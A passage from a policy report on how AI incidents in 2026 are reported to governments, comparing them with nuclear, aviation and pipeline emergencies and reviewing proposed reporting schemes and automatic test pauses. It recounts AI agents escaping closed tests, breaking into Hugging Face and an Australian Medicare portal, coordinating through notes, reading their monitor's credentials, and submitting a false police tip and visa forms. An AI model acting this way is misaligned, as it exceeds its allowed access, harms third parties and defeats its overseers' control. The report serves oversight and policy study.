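| Deadline | "Immediately", with no defined start | For an emergency, 15 minutes to state and local agencies and at most an hour to the NRC, counted from declaration |
| Penalty | None named | Fines and action against the plant's licence |

The legal basis is the weakest part. The Force's leaders cited a memorandum of understanding with the AI companies, evidently the White House Accord that six of them had signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside assessment, and oversight by a board committee, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. None of these is a promise to notify the government. Delo's *Kako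 bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian analysis, points out that no federal law requires notification either and that the Force is not a regulator. Clayton's office spoke of voluntary standards instead of mandatory restrictions when the administration set up the Force, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*.

Clayton told CNBC that the government would pursue wrongdoing through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department, CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports. Legal experts doubt that this will be easy, because legislators did not write anti-hacking and product liability laws with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. Even if a prosecutor might be able to punish a company for what its model did to a website,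 punishing it for waiting ten days to disclose the incident is a separate matter.

The chemical reporting laws also require "immediate" notification without defining the word, but they list the reportable substances and quantities and name the centre to call. An AI company that wanted to obey the Force in October would have had to guess what to report, at what threshold and to whom. It might well have tried, since an angry administration has other ways to hurt a company. But a company deciding at night whether to report an odd log entry needs a more definite rule.

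### From the statement to a procedure

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Michael to design a way for companies to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or 12 February if counted from the meeting, as Stan (2026) does in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

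The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published more usable guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, one of which is to notify the government. It also defines a trigger, the "control incident", which occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. A second category covers near misses.

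This definition is much better than California's. Under it, OpenAI would have had an incident to report on 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. The visa applications would also qualify, because the model went from a practice exercise to a live government service. The police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, so a report would depend on whether inventing a witness broke an "implicit" policy and whether the action was significant, as most police officers would probably consider it.

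The agencies exclude actions that result from an attacker's instructions, such as text planted on a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. Hoefer approves of the distinction because an agent that someone has tricked is a very different problem from one that crosses a boundary by itself. The difference matters to anyone studying the reports later, but in the first hour the company may not know whether an outsider is directing its agent, and it should not have to find out before it calls.

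The guidance also names recipients, perhaps too many. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should notify the parties whose systems its agents compromised and make any reports the law requires, including those to CISA and law enforcement. It can then volunteer details to specialist centres at NIST (the federal standards institute) and the National Security Agency. The October statement adds a demand for immediate reports but doesn't name a recipient. Delo puts the annual budget of NIST's centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The NIST centre may therefore struggle to assess many reports quickly.

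None of this made notification compulsory. On 17 October, eight days after the Force called notification "not optional", Clayton discussed why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

By mid-November the Force was trying incentives. At a closed meeting, officials urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, and to do so for at least the next 12 months, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company with a news page, and its account relies on an unnamed official. If the account is right, the idea is sensible, because fear of liability discourages candid reports. But advice to federal agencies does not bind states or private plaintiffs, and California sued OpenAI within days of the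 meeting.

In early December the administration met the AI companies again. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz, they agreed that auditors and internal teams would be in place by the end of the year and that the oversight committee would first meet by 31 January 2027. These deadlines apply to promises already in the Accord. Michael's reporting procedure does not appear to have become a binding rule.

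The gap also affects diplomacy. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. As Delo observes, neither government can pass on what its own companies have not told it.

### The cryptography warning

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the US government before the public.

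| Who learned | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| The US government | Anthropic and OpenAI | Before the announcement; date not published |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | The US government | Date not published |
| The public | Anthropic and OpenAI | 5 December |

On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect those standards. The NSA presumably already knew about the findings. If so, some of the people who most needed to act had a head start of at least three days.

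Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, it saw no immediate threat. The companies left it to the US government to inform Britain, so they did not have to work out whom to contact in a foreign government, which OpenAI had done badly in Australia. The drawback is that the US government then decides what an ally learns and when.

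The companies withheld the names of the algorithms and the methods they had used. This was prudent, since either would help an attacker before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems. It also left people unsure what was exposed, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Outsiders can't tell how long after discovery the companies made the call, because the dates of discovery aren't public. The call came before the publicity, apparently by several days. In October, by contrast, the State Department had heard from Anthropic only a day before the company published its report, and the Force had heard on the same day.

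This channel worked sooner for three reasons. The companies were looking for weaknesses, so they recognised what they had found, whereas Anthropic had to search old logs to find the visa forms. The flaw was also in somebody else's mathematics, so reporting it showed how capable the companies' models were, whereas reporting an escaped agent gives regulators and plaintiffs evidence of a company's own failure. And it was fairly obvious whom to tell, because NIST sets federal cryptographic standards and the NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks.

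The episode is therefore weak evidence that these companies will report promptly when the news is embarrassing, but it does suggest that they can reach the right officials when they want to. An agency designing an incident channel could start with the contacts the companies used.

### An order without an explanation

Sometimes the government has information about a threat that the company needs. At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, officials ordered Anthropic to roll back Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The officials cited a "national security threat" but gave no details, according to an anonymous source in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*.

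| Clock time | Event | Minutes after first contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials order Anthropic to roll back the models | – |
| 2:30 p.m. | The reported 90-minute limit expires | 90 |
| By 5:30 p.m. | The Commerce Department sends a letter restricting where Anthropic may offer the models and to whom | 270 |

Anthropic began withdrawing the models after the letter arrived; the spoken demand had apparently not been enough. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) identifies the letter as an order to limit foreign access. The letter was backed by export-control law, unlike the Force's statement four months later.

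According to the same source, Anthropic had already tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it. The company asked what the threat was so that it could fix the problem. If officials had found, say, one way around the model's safeguards, Anthropic might have been able to block that method and keep the service running. Without such details, the company could only remove everything. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that such an abrupt cutoff could persuade foreign governments and businesses not to depend on American AI.

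Officials may have had a good reason for saying so little, such as protecting an intelligence source. But an intelligence agency can usually brief a few people with security clearances, and a company that trains models of this kind should have cleared employees.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) contrasts the directive with an executive order from earlier that month, in which the administration had said it would not force AI companies to comply. About two weeks later, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* attributes both interventions to worries about the models' hacking abilities, and reports that the government was to approve OpenAI's early customers one by one.

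The White House has described Michael's assignment as concerning warnings from companies to the government. He should plan at the same time for warnings from the government to companies, with named people at each company who can receive secret information and act on it at any hour.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is the federal proposal that deals most directly with notification. It would give companies seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Department, which would then have 48 hours to inform Congress. Delo reports that the bill has stalled.

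A seven-day deadline is longer than New York's 72 hours, but it would still have improved on what the companies did in 2026. The estimates below of its effects assume that the clock started at discovery.

| Incident | Company's first knowledge | Seven-day deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in its own network | 27 June | 4 July | Agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July |
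| Medicare portal | 12 August | 19 August | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September |
| Visa applications | About 28 September | About 5 October | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October |

The first row assumes that the law would cover an escape that had not yet harmed anyone. In the second row, the notice would have gone to the US government, and an official there would still have had to think to tell the Australian government. A seven-day limit would also be too long for an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face. Telling Congress within 48 hours helps legislators oversee the system, but Congress cannot shut down a model the same day.

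Three larger proposals would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how much they would rely on the company's own account of events.

| Proposal | Main source of information for the government | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
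| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Review before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

Approval before release would not have helped with the 2026 incidents that involved unreleased models in testing. Evaluators inside the companies might have helped because, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, they would not have to wait for the company to decide that it had an incident. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Any bill not passed before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

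## Where time was lost, and how AI incidents differ

Any deadline Congress sets will probably start when a company knows it has an incident, as California's and New York's do. In six of the ten cases below, recognising the incident took longer than any later step on record, so such a deadline would not have prevented most of the delay.

The table shows three intervals: from the first harmful or unauthorised event to recognition, from recognition to notification, and from notification to the recipient's first useful step. For the flights of 11 September, the FAA had to notify the military, which had to respond. A blank cell means the figure is unpublished or does not apply.

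| Case | Time to recognise | Time to notify | Time for the recipient to act | Speed of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2 h 55 min | 7 min (state), 50 min (NRC) | 15 min for the NRC to activate its operations centre | Core badly damaged within 2 h 22 min |
| 11 September 2001, four flights | 0–27 min | 8–38 min | 15 min to launch fighters for American 11 | 16–44 min from first sign to crash |
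| Institute, 2008 | Almost none | 42 min (county), 2 h 1 min (federal) | 4 min to the first shelter advice | Explosion at once, smoke nearing St Albans within 27 min |
| Marshall, 2010 | 17 h 19 min | 2 h 16 min | 16 min to alert 16 agencies | Most of the oil escaped 10–14 h after the rupture |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 1 h 50 min from the earthquake | 9 min | 2 h 18 min to declare an emergency | First explosion after about 25 h |
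| Tumbler Ridge, 2025–26 | | No notice before the attack | | 225–254 days from ban to attack |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | About 9 days | Same day, to Hugging Face | | Administrator-level access in under 13 h |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 5 days 15 h | Break-in within about an hour |
| False police tip, 2026 | 72 days | 9 days | | One form submission |
| Visa applications, 2026 | About 4 months or more for the first | About 10 days | | One form at a time |

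Investigators and reporters studied these cases because something had gone wrong, so the table cannot show how often notification works. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, whose three case studies they chose because the disasters were well documented.

### The failures that recur

Staff at Three Mile Island, Marshall and OpenAI all saw signs of trouble but read them as signs of something familiar: a closed valve, a bubble of vapour, a noisy hacking test. Barkett and colleagues explain such mistakes as the "normalisation of deviance", an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found erosion in the rocket boosters' seals after earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, engineers who wanted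 to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

The idea fits OpenAI fairly well. An employee told TIME that models had broken out of their closed test environments before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

Another, less forgiving explanation is that two OpenAI employees may have recognised the danger and lost the argument, as the Enbridge controller who suspected a leak did. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the two had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

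In several cases one group had information that another needed. The warning from Davis-Besse never reached the control room at Three Mile Island. At Fukushima, the control room crew doubted that the condenser was working, while the emergency team relied on it. County dispatchers near Marshall had taken calls from residents, but an Enbridge manager thought nobody had called. By OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, 54 days before the company opened a security incident, and the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that agents also began finding Hugging Face credentials around the end of May, although OpenAI thinks this had nothing to do with the later breach.

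A duty to notify the government does little to prevent this failure, because the person who makes the call can only pass on what colleagues have told them.

People also waited for full facts. Kan asked questions for most of an hour before approving the emergency declaration, and OpenAI spent at least 29 days validating what its agent had done in Australia. Government agencies do this too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a federal audit of the agency that OpenAI notified. Services Australia reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator over seven years, 117 of them (71%) 50 or more days after becoming aware of the breach. OpenAI told Services Australia sooner than the agency usually told its regulator, though many of the agency's recent breaches involved impostors tricking customers, which is less urgent than an open flaw in a server.

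Some messages went to the wrong place. The NRC's answering service held the news of Three Mile Island for about 40 minutes, flight attendants on two hijacked planes reached a reservations office and a maintenance office, and OpenAI's email sat in a tip-off inbox for a day and a half. Companies in established industries still make this mistake. On 18 September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus emailed the communications department about a fault that had blocked emergency calls, but used an address the department had retired a week earlier. *Australia's telecom company sent outage alerts to wrong emails* (Muzaffar, 2025) reports that the message went unread for more than a day, although Optus had already used the new address for other incidents. The right address might not have helped much, because the email mentioned 10 failed calls when more than 600 had failed and three people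 had died.

In other cases, the message reached someone who lacked the authority to stop the danger. NEADS could launch fighters but could not authorise them to fire, and officials at the off-site centre near Fukushima never found out whether they could give orders. California's emergency office cannot order a company to stop a model. In the AI cases so far, only the developer could shut down its agents, though a victim could lock them out, as Hugging Face did. A notification from an AI company is therefore most useful to organisations that need to protect themselves, and to an official who can ask whether the company has really stopped the danger.

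Secrecy also caused delays. Bayer told its gate guard not to give out information, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about the German-language wiki until Reuters reported on it. American officials ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models without telling it why. Keeping something from the public for a few days can be reasonable. OpenAI left the Medicare breach out of the six misalignment reports it published on 16 September, as Tom's Hardware noticed, but Services Australia had taken the portal offline only the day before and had not finished fixing it. Keeping an incident from an authority or an affected party who could limit the harm is much harder to defend.

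### What carries over from older industries

Governments depend on AI developers' knowledge much as they depend on a pipeline company's, but in both industries outsiders sometimes notice a problem first. Residents smelled the oil at Marshall before Enbridge recognised the leak, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion a week before OpenAI knew about it. The Medicare portal case is more worrying because the government had noticed nothing.

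AI companies also have an incentive to delay notification. Besides fearing lawsuits and bad publicity, they have release dates to meet and competitors to beat. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance, and warns that AI developers could do the same with models they use only internally, which no regulator monitors.

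A more serious difference is that an AI incident may have no instrument reading to show that an emergency has begun. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten incidents and variations of them. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They worked less well for harm that builds up across many people. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation marks the start of an emergency, and sending half a million notifications a week would not help. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when they rise abnormally.

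Their evidence also suggests that part of the measurement gap comes from how legislators wrote the rules. European law on computer failures at financial companies uses thresholds that staff can count, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in losses. The World Health Organization's rules set no minimum scale for smallpox, so a country must report even a single case. An AI agent that reaches the internet from a closed test is about as easy to identify as a case of smallpox, and a team at OpenAI identified one in May.

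Older systems, like AI systems, can do harm far from their operator. Enbridge ran its Michigan pipeline from a control room in Canada, but it knew which counties the pipe crossed and could have exchanged telephone numbers with all of them. OpenAI could not have known whom its agents would reach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that before the agent entered the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, in July, other agents got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service.

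Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The advice is sensible because criminals use agents too, but it leaves organisations paying some of the cost of OpenAI tests they never agreed to take part in.

Operators find it harder to know whom to call when victims are in several countries, as OpenAI's experience in Canada and Australia showed. Using their framework for cross-border cases, Gomez and colleagues discarded an incident they describe as a "failed escalation of credible risk signal". That description would fit Tumbler Ridge, where the company and the police were in different countries. An incident can require a call to another country without requiring an international response.

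The reporting gap before a product's release is mostly legal. Nuclear rules apply to a reactor whether or not it is selling electricity, and Vogtle's operator had to declare an emergency at a reactor shut down for refuelling. Legislators could apply the same principle to AI. California's law already covers unreleased models, although its definition of an incident is narrow.

Stored logs create a less familiar problem, because a company can discover an incident long after it happened. The first failure at Salem went unnoticed for at least three days, but OpenAI and Anthropic were finding incidents that were months old. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not by default monitor the separate system on which it tested models, which may be one reason for the delay. Complete logs also help investigators reconstruct what happened, whereas nobody can go back and test the smoke over Institute. But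 a company may be tempted to assume that an incident found in old logs is over. When OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, the vulnerability was still open, although the agent that had used it was long gone.

### Nuclear power and aviation as models

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature is about bombs, arms races and treaties. A smaller, newer group looks at power plants, aviation and other regulated industries, and Hatz finds this group quite optimistic about governments' ability to adapt their safety rules.

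Kierans and colleagues, one of whom worked at Hugging Face, make perhaps the strongest case for the nuclear model. They argue that a rare accident in either nuclear power or AI could do more damage than any company could pay for, so governments cannot wait for a series of disasters before deciding what to require. They add that strict documentation and outside checks helped aviation to innovate by making liability more predictable. The nuclear model is attractive for notification in particular because the operator and the regulator settle in advance what counts as an emergency.

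*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how this might work without an instrument such as a radiation monitor. A company would write down its safety claims about a system, for example that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk. An event that weakened a claim, such as the system helping a novice to spread malware, would count as an incident. The paper notes that companies would then have a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that a government body could review the claims before deployment.

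The best argument against the nuclear model is that its triggers depend on knowing how the machine can fail. Barkett and colleagues point out that an engineer can inspect a rocket's seal and measure the erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. Kierans and colleagues concede that AI, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen abilities and become dangerous during development. A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, but a table of AI warning signs could be out of date within a few months. Hatz also cites critics who say that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

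These are good reasons not to copy nuclear thresholds, but they hardly count against copying nuclear procedures. The answering service in 1979 and the tip-off inbox in 2026 failed for much the same reason, which had nothing to do with how a reactor or a model works. A permanently staffed line, a named recipient and permission to call before the facts are complete would suit either industry. Hatz also argues that finding out which nuclear policies would not work for AI is useful in itself.

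People who recommend aviation as a model often mean the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes it as collecting confidential reports of safety incidents, and Barkett and colleagues want something similar for AI, with anonymity and no blame. Such a system could reveal near misses that companies now keep to themselves, but it is for learning from incidents afterwards. Aviation has a separate channel for emergencies, which broke down on 11 September 2001, and the FAA had to replace it with an open conference call. A government that copied only the confidential system would still have no way of hearing about an AI emergency in progress.

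### Fast harm and late notice

Some AI incidents are over before a notification could pass through the company and the government. In others, the company has plenty of time and still reports late or not at all. The same incident can involve both problems at different stages.

| Group | Episode | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Harm too fast for notice | Agents gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face | Under 13 hours |
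| Harm too fast for notice | Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster | Within 5½ hours of the alert |
| Harm too fast for notice | An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | About an hour |
| Harm too fast for notice | Models submit the police tip and visa forms | One form at a time |
| Time to spare | OpenAI bans the Tumbler Ridge attacker and does not call the police | 225–254 days until the attack |
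| Time to spare | OpenAI traces an alert to agents in its own network | 14 days until they enter Hugging Face |
| Time to spare | OpenAI knows about the Medicare break-in | At least 29 days until it tells the agency |
| Time to spare | Anthropic knows about the visa forms | About 10 days until it tells the State Department |
| Time to spare | Anthropic knows about the false tip | 9 days until it tells the police |

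Thirteen hours is long enough for an engineer who gets an alert to stop a test, but it is probably too short for the engineer to convince a manager, the manager to notify an agency, and the agency to find somebody who can help, especially on a Saturday.

The volume of activity makes an AI incident even harder to recognize. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports 17,600 actions over five days, an average of about one every 25 seconds, most of which failed. The alarm printer at Three Mile Island fell two hours behind with far less to record.

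A legal deadline would have helped in cases where companies had time to spare, but only after the company knew about the incident. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, most of the delay came before the companies knew, and they could have shortened it by monitoring their models better during the tests.

The fast incidents have so far done less damage than one might expect from their speed. Hugging Face lost some code and had to rebuild its defences, and a spam filter caught the police tip. People died in only one of the AI cases here, Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had at least seven months to notify the authorities. That pattern may not last, because the agents in 2026 were mostly looking for test answers and statistics, and an agent with a more harmful aim could do far more damage in 13 hours.

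## Proposed channels for fast AI incidents

A company can act faster in an emergency if it has already decided what would count as one. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes a reporting scheme based on this idea. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case", a set of safety claims supported by test results. Any later event that weakened one of these claims would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it.

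The company and the agency would each name people to handle these notices. The company would call a phone line or send a short form to an inbox, both staffed at all hours. The form would describe the incident, its effects and the company's response so far. Ortega bases the time limit partly on a rule that gives American laboratories 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health when an engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody was close to falling ill.

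### A worked example

Ortega's example is an attack on an electricity grid. A company has claimed that its model poses no cyber threat because nobody can trick it into ignoring its safeguards. At 09:00 on a Monday, the company discovers that someone has done so and used the model to prepare deceptive emails to the grid's employees. This counts as an incident because it weakens the company's claim. The company blocks the attacker's access and telephones the agency at 15:00, 18 hours before the deadline.

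The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet happened and gives the attacker's network addresses to the police. Twenty days later it starts a fuller investigation, for which it can demand the AI developer's logs and access to the model. It finds the trick that got past the safeguards and orders every developer that had overlooked such emails to add them to its own security case.

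The timing works because the attacker still has to wait for somebody to open an email. If an attack as fast as the one on Hugging Face had begun at 09:00, it would have been nearly half over when the call was made and finished well before the legal deadline.

The scheme's advantage is that staff do much of the thinking in advance. Ortega contrasts it with an OECD definition that covers events that "could plausibly" lead to serious harm. An engineer on call at night may not know whether a flood of internet traffic could plausibly disable a water treatment plant, but can look up what the company has claimed.

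Ortega leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. This could cause many false alarms, because people trick popular chatbots into misbehaving all the time, and each success arguably weakens a claim that the safeguards are robust. Companies could reduce false alarms by putting numbers in their claims, such as the share of such attempts that should fail. Ortega also leaves open whether the agency would have the technical staff to investigate.

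The scheme covers only models the public can use, so it would exclude the unreleased models behind the Medicare break-in and the visa applications. Ortega notes that companies could write their cases earlier, to cover internal use. If OpenAI had claimed in such a case that its tests kept agents off the internet, what the internal team saw on about 26 May would have contradicted the claim. The notice would have been due around 27 May, 45 days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

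### Eight criteria for involving other countries

Gomez and colleagues arrange their criteria for an international response as a series of questions.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause of the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it was military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? |
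| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that other developers or countries share? |

The answers lead to one of three results: escalate the incident internationally, alert other countries, or discard it. An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Gomez and colleagues argue for this because there may be little time to intervene, the harm is likely to be severe and permanent, and nobody can see the whole chain of events. For instance, a developer might see its model explain how to make a pathogen without learning what the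 user did next.

The framework was tested on ten incidents, using the evidence available at each point. Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. State-sponsored hackers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage led to immediate escalation. An exposed database from which security researchers had taken 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes led to an alert, because the harm was small but could easily have been great.

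The severity scale did worse. At its peak, the Grok chatbot's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, but the case scored no higher than level 3 in any category of harm. The framework has no way to add up harm across categories. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless list the case as escalated on severity, after grouping the images together. That is hard to reconcile with the scores and suggests that the assessors relied partly on their own judgement.

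A reporting duty on developers would not have caught some Russian state-run influence campaigns. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that these campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, so intelligence agencies and journalists had to find them. The framework's first question ruled out the Tumbler Ridge case because the chatbot was a possible means of detecting the attacker, not a cause of the attack.

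The study reflects the rules as they stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would probably have met the third criterion as a loss of control, with no need to wait for harm. But most of the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI later described to California's investigators might have met it too, and other governments would soon tire of 80 urgent notices from one company. It would be better for each event to trigger a call to one national authority, which could then decide which other countries needed to know.

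### Preparing before the emergency

China treats AI incidents as part of ordinary emergency planning. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) fits possible AI measures into the four phases of the country's emergency law and compares them with rules in Europe and the United States.

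| Phase | Measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to dangerous abilities; dedicated channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests of models; watching for suspicious requests and for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspending public and internal access to a model; notifying authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that do not assign blame; regular exercises |

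Zhang and colleagues mainly recommend that China require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Developers would then make some decisions before an emergency rather than during one, when people are tired and short of facts. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that companies that rent out computing power could cut off hardware that an escaped model needs, so that somebody other than the developer could stop it.

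They admit that these policies work mainly for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that they depend on companies to test honestly and keep their word. The Hugging Face breach suggests that the policies also have to cover the safety of the tests themselves. OpenAI already had a policy with thresholds for hacking ability, but its agents escaped during a test of that ability. Companies can also drop voluntary promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put the requirements into law.

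### The developers' case for separate channels

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, wants governments to separate information sharing from incident reporting. It describes sharing as a continuous exchange among all participants, whereas reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a definition. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Recipients may use this information only to improve safety and security.

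The Forum argues that taking part in such an exchange should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. This is a fair point, since a developer that tells its rivals about a new way around its safeguards is helping them and should not be penalized for it. The Forum says the first year's exchanges led to concrete improvements but gives no examples.

The Forum's position works less well for an early warning. On 27 June, OpenAI's agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, so under the Forum's approach the alert might have counted as a near miss and stayed in the voluntary channel. Hugging Face would then have heard nothing, because it is not a member. Governments would not have heard either, because the Forum was still only exploring how to share information with them. A fair compromise would protect what a company says in the exchange without changing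 any separate duty to report the event. Companies could then speak freely to each other, but doing so would not replace notifying the authorities.

### Stopping first and notifying afterwards

Every proposal so far depends on a message reaching somebody in time. When an attack takes only hours, the developer usually has to stop it before the government can help, so it matters who has the authority to order this.

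Companies can settle this in advance, as OpenAI has with its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. Governments have fewer options. California's agencies have proposed a power to shut down a model in an emergency, but the legislature has not enacted it. The federal government's June 2026 export-control order to Anthropic only limited who could use the models, so a similar order might do nothing about a model that had escaped from an internal test.

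An automatic pause would be faster. Software outside the agents' reach would halt a test as soon as it detected one of a few listed events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed environment or using administrator credentials that nobody had given it. Staff would then investigate, and someone not running the test would have to approve a restart.

On 19 July this would have stopped OpenAI's agents at 12:03, up to half an hour sooner than under the 30-minute rule. Without better monitoring, it would not have helped with the Medicare portal or the false police tip, because nobody noticed those events when they happened. The software would also need strong protection, because in July the agents read credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm.

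False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 tests a day and the software wrongly pauses one in 500. Staff would have four pauses to clear, which would take two hours at half an hour each. If the software wrongly paused one in 20, clearing the 100 pauses would take 50 hours, and staff would probably start approving restarts without looking. The list of events therefore has to be short.

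An automatic pause could also trigger notification. Nuclear operators have four hours to report an unplanned shutdown of a running reactor. A similar rule could give AI developers four hours to report any automatic pause not shown to be a false alarm. The authorities would get a notice after the immediate danger had passed, and staff would not have to judge how much harm might have followed. A company could avoid such notices by making its software less sensitive, so someone outside the company would have to approve the settings.

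### What exists today

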